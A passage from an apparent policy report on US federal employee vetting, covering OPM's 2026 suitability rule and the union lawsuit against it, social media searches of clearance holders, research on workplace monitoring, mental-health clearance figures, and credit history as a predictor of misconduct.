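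The first exemption should rarely cover an automated alert, since a county court's database is not a confidential source. The last exemption is a bigger obstacle because many alerts come from police or FBI systems. An employee may have to ask the police force or court that created the record to correct it.

A 1988 law on computer matching requires an agency that compares databases under a covered programme to independently verify a match before it acts against anyone. But the law doesn't cover matches for clearance background checks, so clearance holders must rely on agency policy for a protection that people who receive federal benefits have by law.

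Suing under the Privacy Act is also difficult. A person who seeks damages must show that the agency broke the act intentionally or wilfully, and in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) the Supreme Court limited damages to proven financial loss. Someone who spends four anxious months clearing up a false alert and keeps the job would probably recover nothing.

The act allows an agency to share a record with its own staff who need it for their work, but the scope of this permission is disputed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, is helping to bring a case against the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). EFF's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in that case challenges access based on a "need to be prepared" for future events. If courts accepted that justification, agencies could open vetting files to officials who were not working on any current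 case.

### The 2026 suitability rule

Most public trust staff do not hold a security clearance. The government mainly assesses their suitability, meaning whether their character and conduct fit federal employment. OPM has long been able to bar unsuitable applicants. Until this summer it could act against established employees only if they had lied or cheated to get the job. For anything they did later, the employing agency had to use the ordinary dismissal procedure in Chapter 75 of the civil service law.

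A rule that OPM published on 30 June 2026 changed this a month later. According to OPM's *Implementation Guide* (2026), OPM can now order the removal of employees for conduct that occurred after they were hired, and can bar them from jobs across the government. The rule covers the competitive service, which includes most civil servants, and career senior executives, but not contractors. Agencies cannot themselves take these suitability actions against established employees, but they can refer a case to OPM, use Chapter 75, or do both at once.

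The rule also widened the grounds for action to include failing to file tax returns on time, refusing to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the "negligent loss" of government equipment, according to Government Executive's *OPM finalizes ‘Nixonian’ rule centralizing and enabling some federal firings* (2026). Jenny Mattingly of the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on federal management, told the publication that some of the criteria are very broad and that political heads of agencies would interpret them.

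Continuous vetting (CV) can easily lead to such cases. In OPM's example, an alert shows that an employee has been arrested for felony fraud while off duty. The agency should collect the court records and other evidence, then refer the case if the evidence is sufficient. OPM's *Suitability and Fitness Processing Manual* (2026) states that "A CV alert alone is not evidence." A referral also cannot rely on classified information or police intelligence that the employee is not allowed to see. The agency must prove the conduct with evidence it can disclose, or use another procedure.

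These are sensible safeguards against acting on a mistaken match. But the manual also tells agencies to mark the alert as pending and leave it open until OPM decides. While a referral is pending, another agency may not rely on the person's earlier favourable vetting, so an employee whom OPM eventually clears could lose a chance to change jobs.

Before removing an employee, OPM must give them written notice of the charges, access to the material it relied on, and at least 30 days to answer in writing. Since 2 September 2026, any appeal also goes to OPM. Different officials must handle the appeal, and the agency that took the action (sometimes OPM itself) must prove its charges by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning they are more likely true than not. OPM holds a hearing only if the written record leaves an important fact unresolved. According to its manual, courts cannot review the final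 decision.

Previously, an administrative judge at the Merit Systems Protection Board heard the case, and the losing side could appeal to the full board and then the Federal Circuit (Government Executive, 2026). OPM expects its own process to be faster. The board's initial appeals took 109 days on average in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, according to FedManager's *OPM Proposes Taking Over Key Federal Employee Appeals*.

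| What the person may lose | First decision | Chance to be heard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance, contractor | DOHA judge, if the person asks for a hearing | Full hearing with cross-examination | DOHA appeal board |
| Clearance, soldier or civil servant | Adjudicator | Written reply, and a personal appearance on appeal | Panel inside the government |
| Job, suitability action by OPM | OPM | Written reply | OPM |
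| Job, Chapter 75 | Employing agency | Written and oral reply | Merit Systems Protection Board, then Federal Circuit |

The ordinary appeal route has also narrowed. Since 5 October 2026, the board has presumed an agency's penalty reasonable unless it exceeds the maximum reasonable penalty, according to FedManager's *MSPB Finalizes Rule Overhauling Federal Employee Discipline Appeals*.

### The government's reasons and the unions' lawsuit

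OPM's director, Scott Kupor, argued that the government had stronger tools for rejecting applicants with serious misconduct than for dealing with the same misconduct by employees. OPM also said the rule supports continuous vetting by giving agencies a way to act on what the checks find. In *New Rules of the Road*, OPM called the loss of procedural protections "a real tradeoff" but defended the rule as limited to defined grounds.

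The American Federation of Government Employees, three other unions and several of their local branches sued in a federal court in California on 24 August 2026. They represent about a million federal employees. The suit also challenges a separate rule on performance ratings. According to their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), OPM expects half of all removals to become suitability actions.

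The unions mainly argue that Congress has already decided how the government may dismiss employees. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 gives most of them a right to answer charges orally and to appeal to an independent board and then a court. In the unions' view, OPM cannot deny employees those rights by calling a dismissal a suitability action. They add that Congress had good reason to give employees more protection than applicants.

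The government can answer that, since 2015, Chapter 75 itself has excluded suitability actions that OPM takes under its own regulations. The unions could reply that in 2015 OPM used this power over established employees only for dishonesty in getting the job, so Congress was exempting a much narrower set of actions. The outcome may well depend on which reading of the exclusion the court accepts.

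The unions also argue in their complaint that the rule is arbitrary. OPM had justified it partly by the need to stop a dismissed employee from being hired by another agency. The unions answer that OPM could bar such a person when they next applied, without a new way of dismissing people. This seems a strong objection to the removal power, though less so to the power to bar people from future jobs. OPM also cited a survey in which only 41% of supervisors were confident that they could remove someone for serious misconduct. The unions point out that OPM has not shown that Chapter 75 is the cause of this lack of confidence.

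They further object that the regulation lets OPM act "in any case it deems necessary", which they say invites selective punishment of political speech. OPM's manual describes a narrower power, under which OPM can act on conduct after hiring only if the head of the employing agency, or a designated deputy, refers the case. The referral requirement gives employees some protection from OPM, but little from an agency head who wants to remove them.

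AFGE (2026) said the case was at an early stage before Judge Chhabria, who set the first case management conference for 4 December 2026. The rule took effect before the unions sued, and AFGE's list of developments, which runs to early October, includes no order blocking it.

### Evidence of unequal outcomes

No federal agency appears to publish figures on alerts, clearance denials or revocations by race. RAND, a research organisation, has studied the potential for racial bias in the clearance process, including where the judgement of investigators and adjudicators could introduce it. Such a study cannot measure the size of any racial difference in these outcomes.

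The 98% figure does not rule out a large difference in refusal rates, because when nearly everyone passes, one group can still be refused several times as often as another.

The rules make some difference by national origin almost inevitable. Under the federal guidelines, adjudicators treat close ties to people abroad as a possible source of "foreign influence" and consider which country is involved. A first-generation American with parents in China will therefore face questions that a colleague with parents in Ohio will not. The purpose is reasonable, since foreign governments do put pressure on relatives, but outsiders cannot tell whether adjudicators give such ties more weight than the risk justifies.

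Espionage is so rare that these ties are probably weak evidence about any one person. Herbig's count implies about one new case a year per 1.5 million clearance holders. If having relatives in a certain country made someone ten times as likely to spy, the chance would still be about one in 150,000 a year. That risk might justify a briefing on how foreign intelligence services approach people, but on its own it is a poor reason to end someone's career.

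The clearest example of a dispute over bias in vetting is at the State Department, which used to bar some diplomats with family or other ties to a country from serving there or working on issues related to it. Asian American staff complained that these restrictions affected them unfairly, and in 2023 the department announced that it would stop attaching them to clearances. The complaints show that the policy disadvantaged some staff, but they do not measure bias in clearance decisions generally.

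### What automation could change

Automation could make vetting fairer in some respects. Applying a fixed rule would avoid two adjudicators treating the same unpaid debt differently. Software can also hide a person's name and birthplace from the analyst who first assesses an alert. Continuous vetting has replaced most routine interviews with neighbours, so the file is less likely to reflect their prejudices.

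A rule applied consistently still reproduces any inequality in the records, for example where police stop members of one group more often for the same behaviour. Name matching can add to this inequality, because a system that works well for "Katherine Smith" may do worse with a Korean surname that millions of people share, or an Arabic name with several English spellings.

Continuous checking also gives the same error more chances to occur. Suppose an analyst visits her mother in Taiwan twice a year and always reports the trip, but the system fails to match one report in ten and raises an alert. Over five years she has a 65% chance of at least one false alert, while a colleague who goes abroad once in that time has a 10% chance. If reviewers cleared every alert, revocation figures would show no difference between the two, but the analyst would still have spent more time under an open alert,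 which can delay a job move.

A useful test would therefore compare alerts, false alerts and waiting times across groups, as well as final decisions. The standard clearance questionnaire covers birthplace and citizenship but not race, so DCSA could start with national origin and obtain race by linking its files to personnel records. Its continuous vetting service had 3.8 million people enrolled in 2024, which would be enough to detect quite small differences in alert rates between groups.

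Agencies look unlikely to publish alert counts by race at present. According to OPM, the Justice Department objected to the federal guidelines on adverse impact on the grounds that they encourage "race-conscious decision-making". That opinion does not by itself forbid anyone to count alerts by race, but it gives agencies little encouragement to do so.

DCSA could run a narrower test without collecting anyone's race. It could create pairs of fictional files that differ only in the name or birthplace, and send them through both the software and the analysts. If one version of a file drew more alerts or took longer to clear, that would be direct evidence of unequal treatment. The test would miss any bias already in the police records, because both files in a pair would contain the same records.

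## Government searches of employees' social media and the effect of monitoring on behaviour

Most alerts in the federal programme come from official records of events, such as arrests or unpaid debts, whereas social media posts mainly record what people think. A government that searches these posts may end up punishing people for lawful opinions. Employees who expect a search can also delete or hide their posts, or stop posting, so the value of such searches depends partly on how people behave when they believe someone is watching.

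### What Directive 5 allows

James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed Security Executive Agent Directive 5 in May 2016. It allows but does not require agencies to use public social media in clearance decisions, according to his office's press release, *DNI Clapper Signs New Policy on Social Media for Federal Background Investigations* (ODNI, 2016).

ODNI's directive, *Collection, Use, and Retention of Publicly Available Social Media Information* (2016), defines "public" broadly, as anything the public can access online or get by subscription or purchase. An agency may collect this material only after the person has signed the release in the clearance questionnaire. The material must concern the person's associations, behaviour or conduct and bear on the adjudicative guidelines, the 13 headings under which adjudicators judge clearance cases.

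Suppose an engineer with a security clearance posts a photo of a cocaine party, an offer to help a group that is planning to attack officials, and an insult about the president. The photo is relevant to the guideline about drugs, and the offer is relevant to the one about allegiance. The insult is not relevant to any of the 13 guidelines, so the directive gives the agency no authority to collect it.

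Agencies may not ask for passwords, make anyone log in to a private account, send friend requests, or use a third party to bypass someone's privacy settings. They may not deliberately collect information about the friends of the person being vetted, unless the information raises a national security concern or they must report a crime. If a post looks disqualifying, investigators must make "reasonably exhaustive efforts" to verify that it concerns the right person. An agency cannot deny or revoke a clearance solely because of an unverified post.

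These limits apply only to vetting. Agencies may still make other lawful inquiries, so the directive does not restrict a manager who receives a screenshot from an angry colleague. The directive also does not specify how much weight to give a post. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a trade association, asked in *Reel Life vs Real Life* (2023) whether liking one post by a member of a white supremacist militia is enough to raise doubts about someone, and whether the number of likes matters.

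### What the pilots found

The best-documented pilot dates from 2009, and ODNI released its records to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (ODNI, 2010). A private firm, Corporate Risk International, searched news, blogs and social networks for information about 349 people who had agreed to take part. Its researchers labelled a finding "adverse" if it showed illegal drug use or gave away too much about the person's work. A milder label, "noteworthy", covered profanity, possible underage drinking and "extreme religious and/or political views".

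The firm reported adverse information in 28% of cases, or about 98 people, according to GovLoop's *Cyber Vetting for Security Clearances*. It classed 13% of the adverse findings as possible illegal activity. Some of the findings probably concerned strangers, because the researchers kept a post in the data even when they could not rule out that it belonged to a namesake. The search also missed adverse information, because participants knew about it and could delete posts beforehand, and because the firm did not know their screen names. The firm had a commercial interest in the results, since it recommended that the government adopt such searches and included a sample price list of $375 to $650 per person.

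The National Security Agency (NSA) later ran searches on 175 of its own employees. About 45% of the searches returned information that matched its criteria for judging candidates, some of it new to the agency, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Wants to Automate Social-Media Checks on Clearance Holders* (2016). The agency called the test a success. But criteria that match nearly half of a group of already vetted employees cannot by themselves separate dangerous employees from ordinary ones. If 28% of the 3.8 million people DCSA was vetting in 2024 had an adverse finding, reviewers would have about a million cases to examine.

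Neither set of published results includes a follow-up on who later did harm, so the precision of these searches is unknown. In *Social Media Use in Clearance Investigations Act of 2017* (2018), a report on the bill of that name, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform complained that only some pilot results were public and that those contained no clear analyses or conclusions. The bill would have required the White House budget office to report on the pilots, their legal obstacles and the likely cost of wider use.

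### Why most agencies held back

Cost was one reason. Members of Congress heard in 2016 that the checks would add $100 to $500 to each investigation, or $100 million to $500 million a year for about a million investigations, as Nextgov's *Federal background checks could soon factor in social media* (2016) reported. Much of the money would have paid for people to read posts. Lang, Chandler and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC)*, said that pilot programs had found relevant information, some of it available nowhere else, but that an analyst had to review the results because the software of the time could not interpret sarcasm, idioms or exaggeration. Language models have since become much better at this, which makes cost a weaker objection.

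Better software helps less with aliases. William Evanina, then the government's head of counterintelligence, said there was no real way to identify "Bob Smith, who is really Tom Jones online", according to MeriTalk. Employees can usually hide an account by using a different name, so searches most easily find those with nothing to hide.

Agencies also lacked trained staff and guidance on which posts to collect and how to assess them, and they worried about privacy lawsuits, according to ClearanceJobs' *Future Use of Social Media in Continuous Vetting*. These concerns also affected the screening of recruits. A Pentagon research project commissioned in 2016 identified several potential problems with the data it might gather, and officials said even a pilot would need extensive legal review (DOD News (2020)).

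### Whether routine searches have begun

In 2021 Pentagon officials said that checks of public posts would probably begin soon, according to HSToday's *Pentagon Begins 'Continuous Vetting' of All Troops for Insider Threats, Extremism*. Two years later, INSA reported that continuous vetting still did not use social media. In *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a recent guide for applicants, Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues list the programme's seven kinds of data, which do not include social media. The Performance Accountability Council's latest progress report does not mention social media among its milestones either.

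There is no public sign that the main programme was routinely searching posts by late 2026, although a missing milestone is weak evidence on its own. Individual agencies can still search them. Raw Story's *How the government's social media screening fails to flag extremists from within* quotes Mark Frownfelter, a counterintelligence official, as saying that agencies may use social media checks and "implement it the way they want".

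The searches that do take place seem to have ended few clearances. Sean Bigley, a security clearance lawyer, knew of one case in which security officials had denied a clearance based on their own monitoring, according to Nextgov's *Social Media Monitoring in the Security Clearance Process*. More often, someone sees a post and reports it. One lawyer's caseload is a small sample, and Bigley would not have heard about posts that led only to extra questions.

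### The Teixeira leak

Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. From 2022 he shared secrets, many about the war in Ukraine, with other users of the chat service Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Because he leaked through social media, the case seems a strong argument for searching employees' social media.

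But Teixeira posted on private servers, which Directive 5 does not allow investigators to search, and they would also have had to connect his username to him. ClearanceJobs' *Finding the Connections Between Social Media Screenings and Insider Threats Prevention* (2023) made the same point about aliases and concluded that AI screening might or might not have prevented such leaks. The New York Times later reported that he had also posted secrets in a larger group of about 600 people, which anyone could join through a public link. An agency might argue that this group was public, but it would still have needed a reason to look there.

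Teixeira's colleagues knew much more. According to Air Force memos that prosecutors filed in court, a member of the unit saw him taking notes on intelligence in September 2022, and supervisors told him to stop. They warned him again in October after he asked detailed questions about intelligence. In January 2023 a colleague saw him reading material that was unrelated to his job.

The Air Force inspector general's report, released in December 2023, found that members and leaders of Teixeira's unit knew of as many as four questionable incidents. A few people knew more and deliberately did not report all of it, because they feared that security officials might "overreact". The inspector general concluded that a full report from any of them would probably have shortened the leak by several months. The unit also had not been told about possible concerns from Teixeira's background investigation,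 and knowing about them might have made it act faster. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

In this case, ordinary reporting was more likely to work than a search of public posts. The colleagues' reason for keeping quiet also matters for continuous vetting, because people may be more willing to report a worrying incident if they expect a measured response, such as a conversation and a check of the computer logs, than if they expect the system to end a young airman's career.

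Reality Winner is a better example for supporters of searches. In 2017, while working for an NSA contractor, she gave a news site a secret report on Russian hacking. The House committee noted that she had previously shared suspicious posts in public, and cited an article about a tweet in which she called President Trump an "orange fascist". She posted the tweet publicly but under the name "Sara Winners", so investigators would have had to connect the account to her. A search for such insults would also flag every other clearance holder who had publicly insulted a president, and nearly all of them would be harmless.

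### Reports of loyalty monitoring in 2025

In April 2025 Reuters reported that the Trump administration was using AI to search at least one federal agency's communications for hostility to the president and his agenda. Its unnamed sources said political appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, was introducing the system. It would search work tools such as Microsoft Teams for language hostile to Trump or Musk.

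The EPA said that it was considering AI to make its administration more efficient but was not using it to make personnel decisions with Musk's team. That statement neither confirmed nor denied that software was reading messages. Nothing made public since then appears to confirm that the system was in use or to show what it flagged. Even a false report could affect behaviour, because the managers had reason to pass the warning on to their staff.

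There is firmer evidence that agencies have punished or questioned staff over what they said, which does not require AI. In July 2025 the EPA put about 140 employees on leave after they signed an open letter criticising its policies. That month the New York Times reported that the FBI had asked some employees during polygraph tests whether they had said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel.

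The largest known set of cases followed the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to look for military personnel who had mocked or condoned it. The Washington Post later reported nearly 300 investigations of service members, civilian employees and contractors. The Secret Service also put an agent on leave over a Facebook post about Kirk. Volunteers did much of the searching, collecting screenshots and tagging officials. Directive 5 does little to restrain this kind of searching, which is less likely to catch people with no enemies online, whatever they have written.

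### When the government may punish speech

The First Amendment protects public employees, though less fully than it protects other citizens. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled for a teacher whose school board had dismissed him for criticising its finances in a letter to a newspaper. Courts now ask, in roughly this order:

1. Did the employee speak as a citizen? *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) removed protection from statements that employees make as part of their official duties.
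2. Did the speech concern a public matter, such as politics, and not just a private grievance?
3. Does the employee's interest in speaking outweigh the employer's interest in running an efficient service? An employer can rely on a reasonable prediction of disruption, and the employee's role matters.
4. Was the speech the reason for the punishment, or would the employer have taken the same action anyway?

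Offensive speech can pass this test. In *Rankin v. McPherson* (1987), a clerk in a Texas constable's office told a colleague, after hearing that President Reagan had been shot, "If they go for him again, I hope they get him." The Court held 5–4 that the constable could not dismiss her for it, because she had no policing duties and the remark had not disrupted the office. The case helps federal staff who wrote about Kirk, but it does not settle their claims, because a post that thousands of people read can cause more disruption than a private remark.

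In an early ruling in September 2025, a federal judge ordered the University of South Dakota to temporarily reinstate a professor it was trying to dismiss over a post about Kirk, because the university had not shown that the post caused real disruption. The professor was a state employee, but the same test applies to federal civilian employees. Service members have much weaker protection because military law restricts their speech more tightly.

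The government has a heavier burden when it restricts speech in advance. Congress had barred most federal employees from accepting payment for speeches and articles, even on subjects unrelated to their work. In *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), the Supreme Court rejected the ban as applied to staff below the most senior grades. The government had to show that the speech's "necessary impact on the actual operation" of government outweighed the interests of a large group of employees and their potential audiences. A rule forbidding employees to criticise the administration online would probably fail this test.

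Monitoring that involves no rule or punishment is harder to challenge in court. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court refused to hear a claim by people who said the Army's surveillance of political activity had discouraged them from speaking, because they had not shown a specific harm or a threat of one. An employee who loses a job over a post can therefore sue, but one who stops posting because an agency might be reading usually cannot. Evidence of this self-censorship has to come from researchers, since courts will rarely measure it.

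### How surveillance affects speech

Jon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda. When newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about mass surveillance by the NSA in June 2013, views immediately fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Other groups of articles showed no similar change. The study was not a randomised experiment, so changes in the news about terrorism may explain part of the drop.

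Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) was randomised but measured only stated intentions. Some of its 255 participants read a reminder that the NSA monitors online activity. All 255 then saw a mock Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State and said how willing they would be to comment on, share or like it. The reminder reduced willingness to speak among those who both believed that most others disagreed with them and considered surveillance justified, but not among participants in general. Clearance holders could be more affected than the average participant, because they have agreed to vetting, may often consider it justified and could lose their jobs.

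Direct evidence about clearance holders is mostly anecdotal. Bigley advises clients to make their accounts private. Another clearance lawyer, Daniel Meyer, tells his to "pull back a bit" on dating apps, according to Military Times' *Mental health doesn't cost troops security clearances, data shows* (2023). Both pieces of advice lead people to change lawful behaviour, and private accounts also reduce what a search can find. Rumours may have similar effects. In 2021 a Reddit discussion warned that clearance holders could now lose their jobs over one wrong post, although the programme was not searching social media, according to ClearanceJobs' *Social Media Not a Part of DoD's Current Continuous Vetting Program* (2021).

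### Whether monitoring reduces misconduct

Workplace research finds that monitoring has a small average effect on bad behaviour and, if anything, increases it, though employers often expect it to be a deterrent. Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples with 23,461 workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, but found that it increased stress. Workers had better attitudes when monitoring was more open and less invasive. Another meta-analysis, by Siegel and colleagues (2022), found a correlation of about 0.09 between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour such as theft or deliberate slow work. If half of all workers were monitored and half behaved badly, that correlation would mean that about 54.5% of the monitored workers behaved badly, compared with 45.5% of the others.

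Thiel and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those under monitoring admitted to more rule-breaking, including unapproved breaks and theft of equipment. Such a correlation could arise because employers monitor workplaces that already have problems, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave about 200 other employees tasks on which it was possible to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. This half cheated more. The researchers suggest that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct, an effect that was weaker among people who felt fairly treated. The experiment measured actual cheating, whereas the survey relied on self-reports, but participants had far less at stake than their careers.

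Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) found the opposite in a study of real theft at 392 American restaurants that introduced software to flag suspicious transactions by waiting staff. Identifiable theft fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant, and sales rose. The software counted only the kinds of theft it could detect, so some staff may have switched to other methods unnoticed. Even so, the result suggests that monitoring can deter misconduct when it targets a specific act that staff know it will catch. When monitoring vaguely assesses a person's character, they have no such clear rule to follow. This difference may explain why the studies disagree, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

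Schlund and Zitek (2024) compared monitoring by AI with monitoring by people. In two of their four experiments, participants produced fewer ideas in a brainstorming task when they believed an algorithm, rather than a human, was evaluating them. In another, 814 people imagined working in a call centre, and those with algorithmic monitoring reported stronger intentions to resist it or leave. This experiment measured only intentions, not behaviour. Describing the AI as a way to help workers improve, rather than to judge them, reduced the resistance, but an agency could hardly describe a clearance check that way.

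None of these studies set out to recruit clearance holders. Police officers are perhaps the closest group that researchers have studied in a large trial. In Washington, D.C., Yokum and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned body cameras among 2,224 officers and found no detectable effect on complaints or the use of force. But the cameras recorded officers only at work, while continuous vetting extends into people's private lives.

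The government could run a much better study. Agencies have enrolled public trust staff in continuous vetting at different times, so researchers could compare those already enrolled with those still waiting. They could measure actual behaviour, rather than what people say they would do, by counting resignations, insurance claims for therapy and internal reports about colleagues.

### Mental-health care as a test

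In a 2018 survey by RAND, about a third of service members said that seeking mental-health treatment would damage a person's career. The fear of losing a clearance is one part of this, and it can be compared with published figures from the Defense Department:

| Period | Cases decided | Denials or revocations | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2018 | 2.3 million | 12 on psychological conditions alone | 1 in 192,000 |
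| 2012–2023 | almost 5.4 million | 68 on psychological conditions alone | 1 in 79,000 |
| 2013–2023 | more than 7.7 million | 1,165, apparently on psychological conditions and other grounds | 1 in 6,600 |

The first row comes from ClearanceJobs, the second from Military Times and the third from the Department of War's *Get the Facts About Mental Health and Security Clearances*. The last two rows cover overlapping periods, but their totals differ by more than 2 million, probably because officials counted different kinds of case. The first two rows suggest that the rate of denials more than tripled after 2018, from one in 192,000 to about one in 55,000, unless the counting also changed between them.

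These shares understate the risk to someone with a diagnosis, because most people in the totals had no psychological condition on file. Military Times reported that 1.8% of the 5.4 million cases, or about 97,000, involved such a condition. Of those people, around one in 1,400 lost or failed to get a clearance for that reason alone. If 1.8% of the 7.7 million cases also involved a condition, the 1,165 denials come to about one in 120 of those cases. That figure is still low, and it is more useful to someone deciding whether to see a therapist.

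Michael Priester, chief psychologist for DCSA's adjudicators, told Military Times that a review of nearly 100,000 cases had found nobody who lost or failed to get a clearance simply for seeking care. This is reassuring about seeking treatment, but less so about what treatment can reveal. Adjudicators look more closely at conditions such as psychotic disorders, he said, though none is automatically disqualifying, and they mainly consider whether the person is following medical advice. The published figures also leave out people who kept their clearances after a long delay or a temporary suspension, and employees may reasonably fear those outcomes too.

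Officials have tried to reduce the fear of losing a clearance for seeking care. The new vetting questionnaire asks only about hospital stays and treatment in the past five years, whereas some of the old questions began with "Have you ever". John Batka of the Defense Health Agency said research links higher perceived stigma to less willingness to seek care. This correlation does not separate the fear of losing a clearance from other worries, such as what colleagues will think.

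Continuous vetting should add little to the medical risk, because medical records are not among the seven kinds of data it uses. DCSA normally learns about treatment from the employee's own answers or from someone else's report. But avoiding care can lead to an alert, for example when a person with untreated depression stops paying the mortgage and the missed payments appear on a credit report.

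## Credit records as a sign of employee risk

The US government's continuous vetting searches data including credit reports, so a federal reviewer can learn of an employee's missed mortgage payment. Private employers in the US can also order credit reports on existing staff, with the person's written consent, when deciding whom to promote or dismiss, according to Demos (2016), a think tank that campaigns against the practice. The reports cover loans, card balances, late payments, bankruptcies and debts in collection, but usually leave out the credit score that lenders use.

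### Why debt might matter

Employers who check credit usually rely on one of two theories. The first is that debt gives people a motive to steal, take bribes or sell secrets. When the EEOC sued an employer for checking credit, in *EEOC v. Kaplan Higher Education Corporation*, Judge Raymond Kethledge (2014) pointed out that the agency's own personnel handbook says overdue debts "increase temptation to commit illegal or unethical acts". The second theory is that people who pay their bills on time may also be careful and reliable at work.

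If debt is a motive, the risk should rise when someone falls into debt and drop once they repay it. If late payment instead reflects character, a record from five years ago should be nearly as informative as today's.

A hiring check already shows long-standing bad credit. Continuous credit monitoring adds later changes, such as a new default or bankruptcy, so its value depends mostly on the theory that financial trouble gives employees a motive for misconduct. A default after fifteen years of prompt payment is weak evidence of bad character, which would presumably have shown itself earlier. The default is more likely the result of a layoff, a divorce or an illness in the family.

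Sudden wealth can also be a warning sign, but credit reports reveal it poorly because they show neither income nor savings. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who was in debt after a divorce, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and later bought a $540,000 house with cash. A cash purchase adds no mortgage to a credit report, and paying off old debts makes the report look better. Property records and banks' reports of suspicious transactions, which the federal programme also searches, would have been more likely to expose Ames. A colleague reported his spending, but the CIA was slow to follow it up.

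### What the validity studies measured

*Late Payments and Leery Applicants* (2009), a review of credit checks in hiring, found almost no research on whether they work. There is more research now, but nearly all of it measures outcomes such as supervisors' ratings rather than fraud or espionage.

In 2004, Jerry Palmer and Laura Koppes, then at Eastern Kentucky University, presented one of the earliest studies of whether credit reports predict job performance and termination, which a large employer had requested and paid for. Fremstad (2010), in *Discrediting Workers*, a paper for Demos, describes the sample as 178 people in financial services and collections jobs, 108 of them still employed and 70 terminated. Nothing in the credit reports predicted termination. The only significant link with performance ratings was that employees with more payments 30 days late had better ratings.

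The same two researchers, Bryan and Palmer, later published *Do job applicant credit histories predict performance appraisal ratings or termination decisions?* (2012). It also covered 178 employees, probably the same ones, so the two reports should count as one result. Bryan and Palmer found no link between credit history and misconduct citations either, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Credit Screenings Lead to Unfair Hiring*.

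A sample of 178 is too small to rule out a weak link. If the true correlation were 0.10, a study of that size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Pooling studies helps, and the conference presentation *Validating the use of Criminal and Financial History in Employee Selection* (Aamodt, 2018) pooled several. Michael Aamodt, a consultant, had been an expert witness for the employer in the EEOC's lawsuit.

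| Outcome | Studies | People | Correlation with bad credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work problems | 13 | 11,025 | 0.12 |
| Discipline | 8 | 9,341 | 0.10 |
| Absenteeism | 6 | 1,844 | 0.19 |
| Performance ratings | 4 | 674 | −0.15 |

The result for performance ratings is uncertain because its 90% interval includes zero. The other results are weak but probably real. In the same presentation, criminal records, which employers check most often, had a correlation of only 0.07 with work problems, so bad credit was a slightly better predictor.

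To see what a correlation of 0.10 means for an alert, suppose that 20% of employees have bad credit and that 5% of all employees face discipline in a given period. Employees with bad credit would then be more than twice as likely to face discipline as the rest, at about 9.5% compared with 3.9%. But more than nine in ten employees with bad credit would not be disciplined, and 62% of the people disciplined would have good credit.

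Absenteeism has the strongest correlation in the table, but cause and effect are also hardest to separate in this case. Money worries may keep people from work, but a serious illness can cause both absences and unpaid bills. A vetting system that flagged unpaid bills would therefore flag some employees because they had been ill.

Bernerth, Taylor and colleagues (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dispositional Antecedents and Performance-Related Outcomes of Credit Scores*, tested the character theory more directly. They compared employees' actual credit scores with their answers to personality questionnaires and their supervisors' reports on their work. People with higher scores were more conscientious and less agreeable. They performed their tasks better and did more to help the organisation beyond their duties. But credit scores did not predict workplace deviance, such as theft or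 falsifying records.

The study supports the idea that credit reflects conscientiousness, but not the use of credit to find thieves. However, supervisors can report only the deviance they know about, so they may rate a careful embezzler highly. The study also relied on credit scores, which summarize credit records and which employers usually cannot buy.

Weaver (2015), in *Is Credit Status a Good Signal of Productivity?*, used a national survey that had followed people since 1979, when they were between 14 and 21. According to strategy+business' *No Credit Where Credit Reports Are Due*, Weaver took workers with no obvious credit problems and compared those who later developed bad credit with those who did not. This design is unusually relevant to continuous vetting. If bad credit revealed a lasting flaw, the workers who later developed it should have been less productive. Weaver found no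 significant relationship between productivity and the part of credit status that reflects lasting character.

This is evidence against treating a new default as a sign of bad character. The study measured productivity, so it does not show whether the default creates a motive to steal.

The study closest to the federal programme is by Oppler and colleagues (2004), as summarised in Matsumoto's *The Unique Contribution of Credit Information in the Selection Process* (2019). It found that federal employees who had been through a bankruptcy, a court judgment for unpaid debt or a loan delinquency of more than 180 days were significantly more likely to behave counterproductively at work. Employees reported their finances in a questionnaire when hired and every five years afterwards, so the study did not test credit reports. It suggests that serious debt is a better warning sign than an occasional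 late payment, which predicted neither worse ratings nor termination in the Palmer and Koppes sample.

Mandy Matsumoto found that applicants with more overdue accounts, and accounts overdue for longer, received lower ratings in an employer's selection process. This shows that the selectors gave weight to debt, but not that they were right to do so.

*Does worrying about money motivate counterproductive work behavior?* (2024) studied worry about money instead of credit records, surveying 180 American workers three times at two-week intervals. Its results suggest that money worries lead to bad behaviour mainly by leaving people's psychological needs unmet, and less by using up their capacity to think. The paper recommends pay and benefits that shield employees from such worries. If these results are right, an employer who suspends someone's pay after a debt alert could make the original problem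 worse.

### Money in fraud and espionage cases

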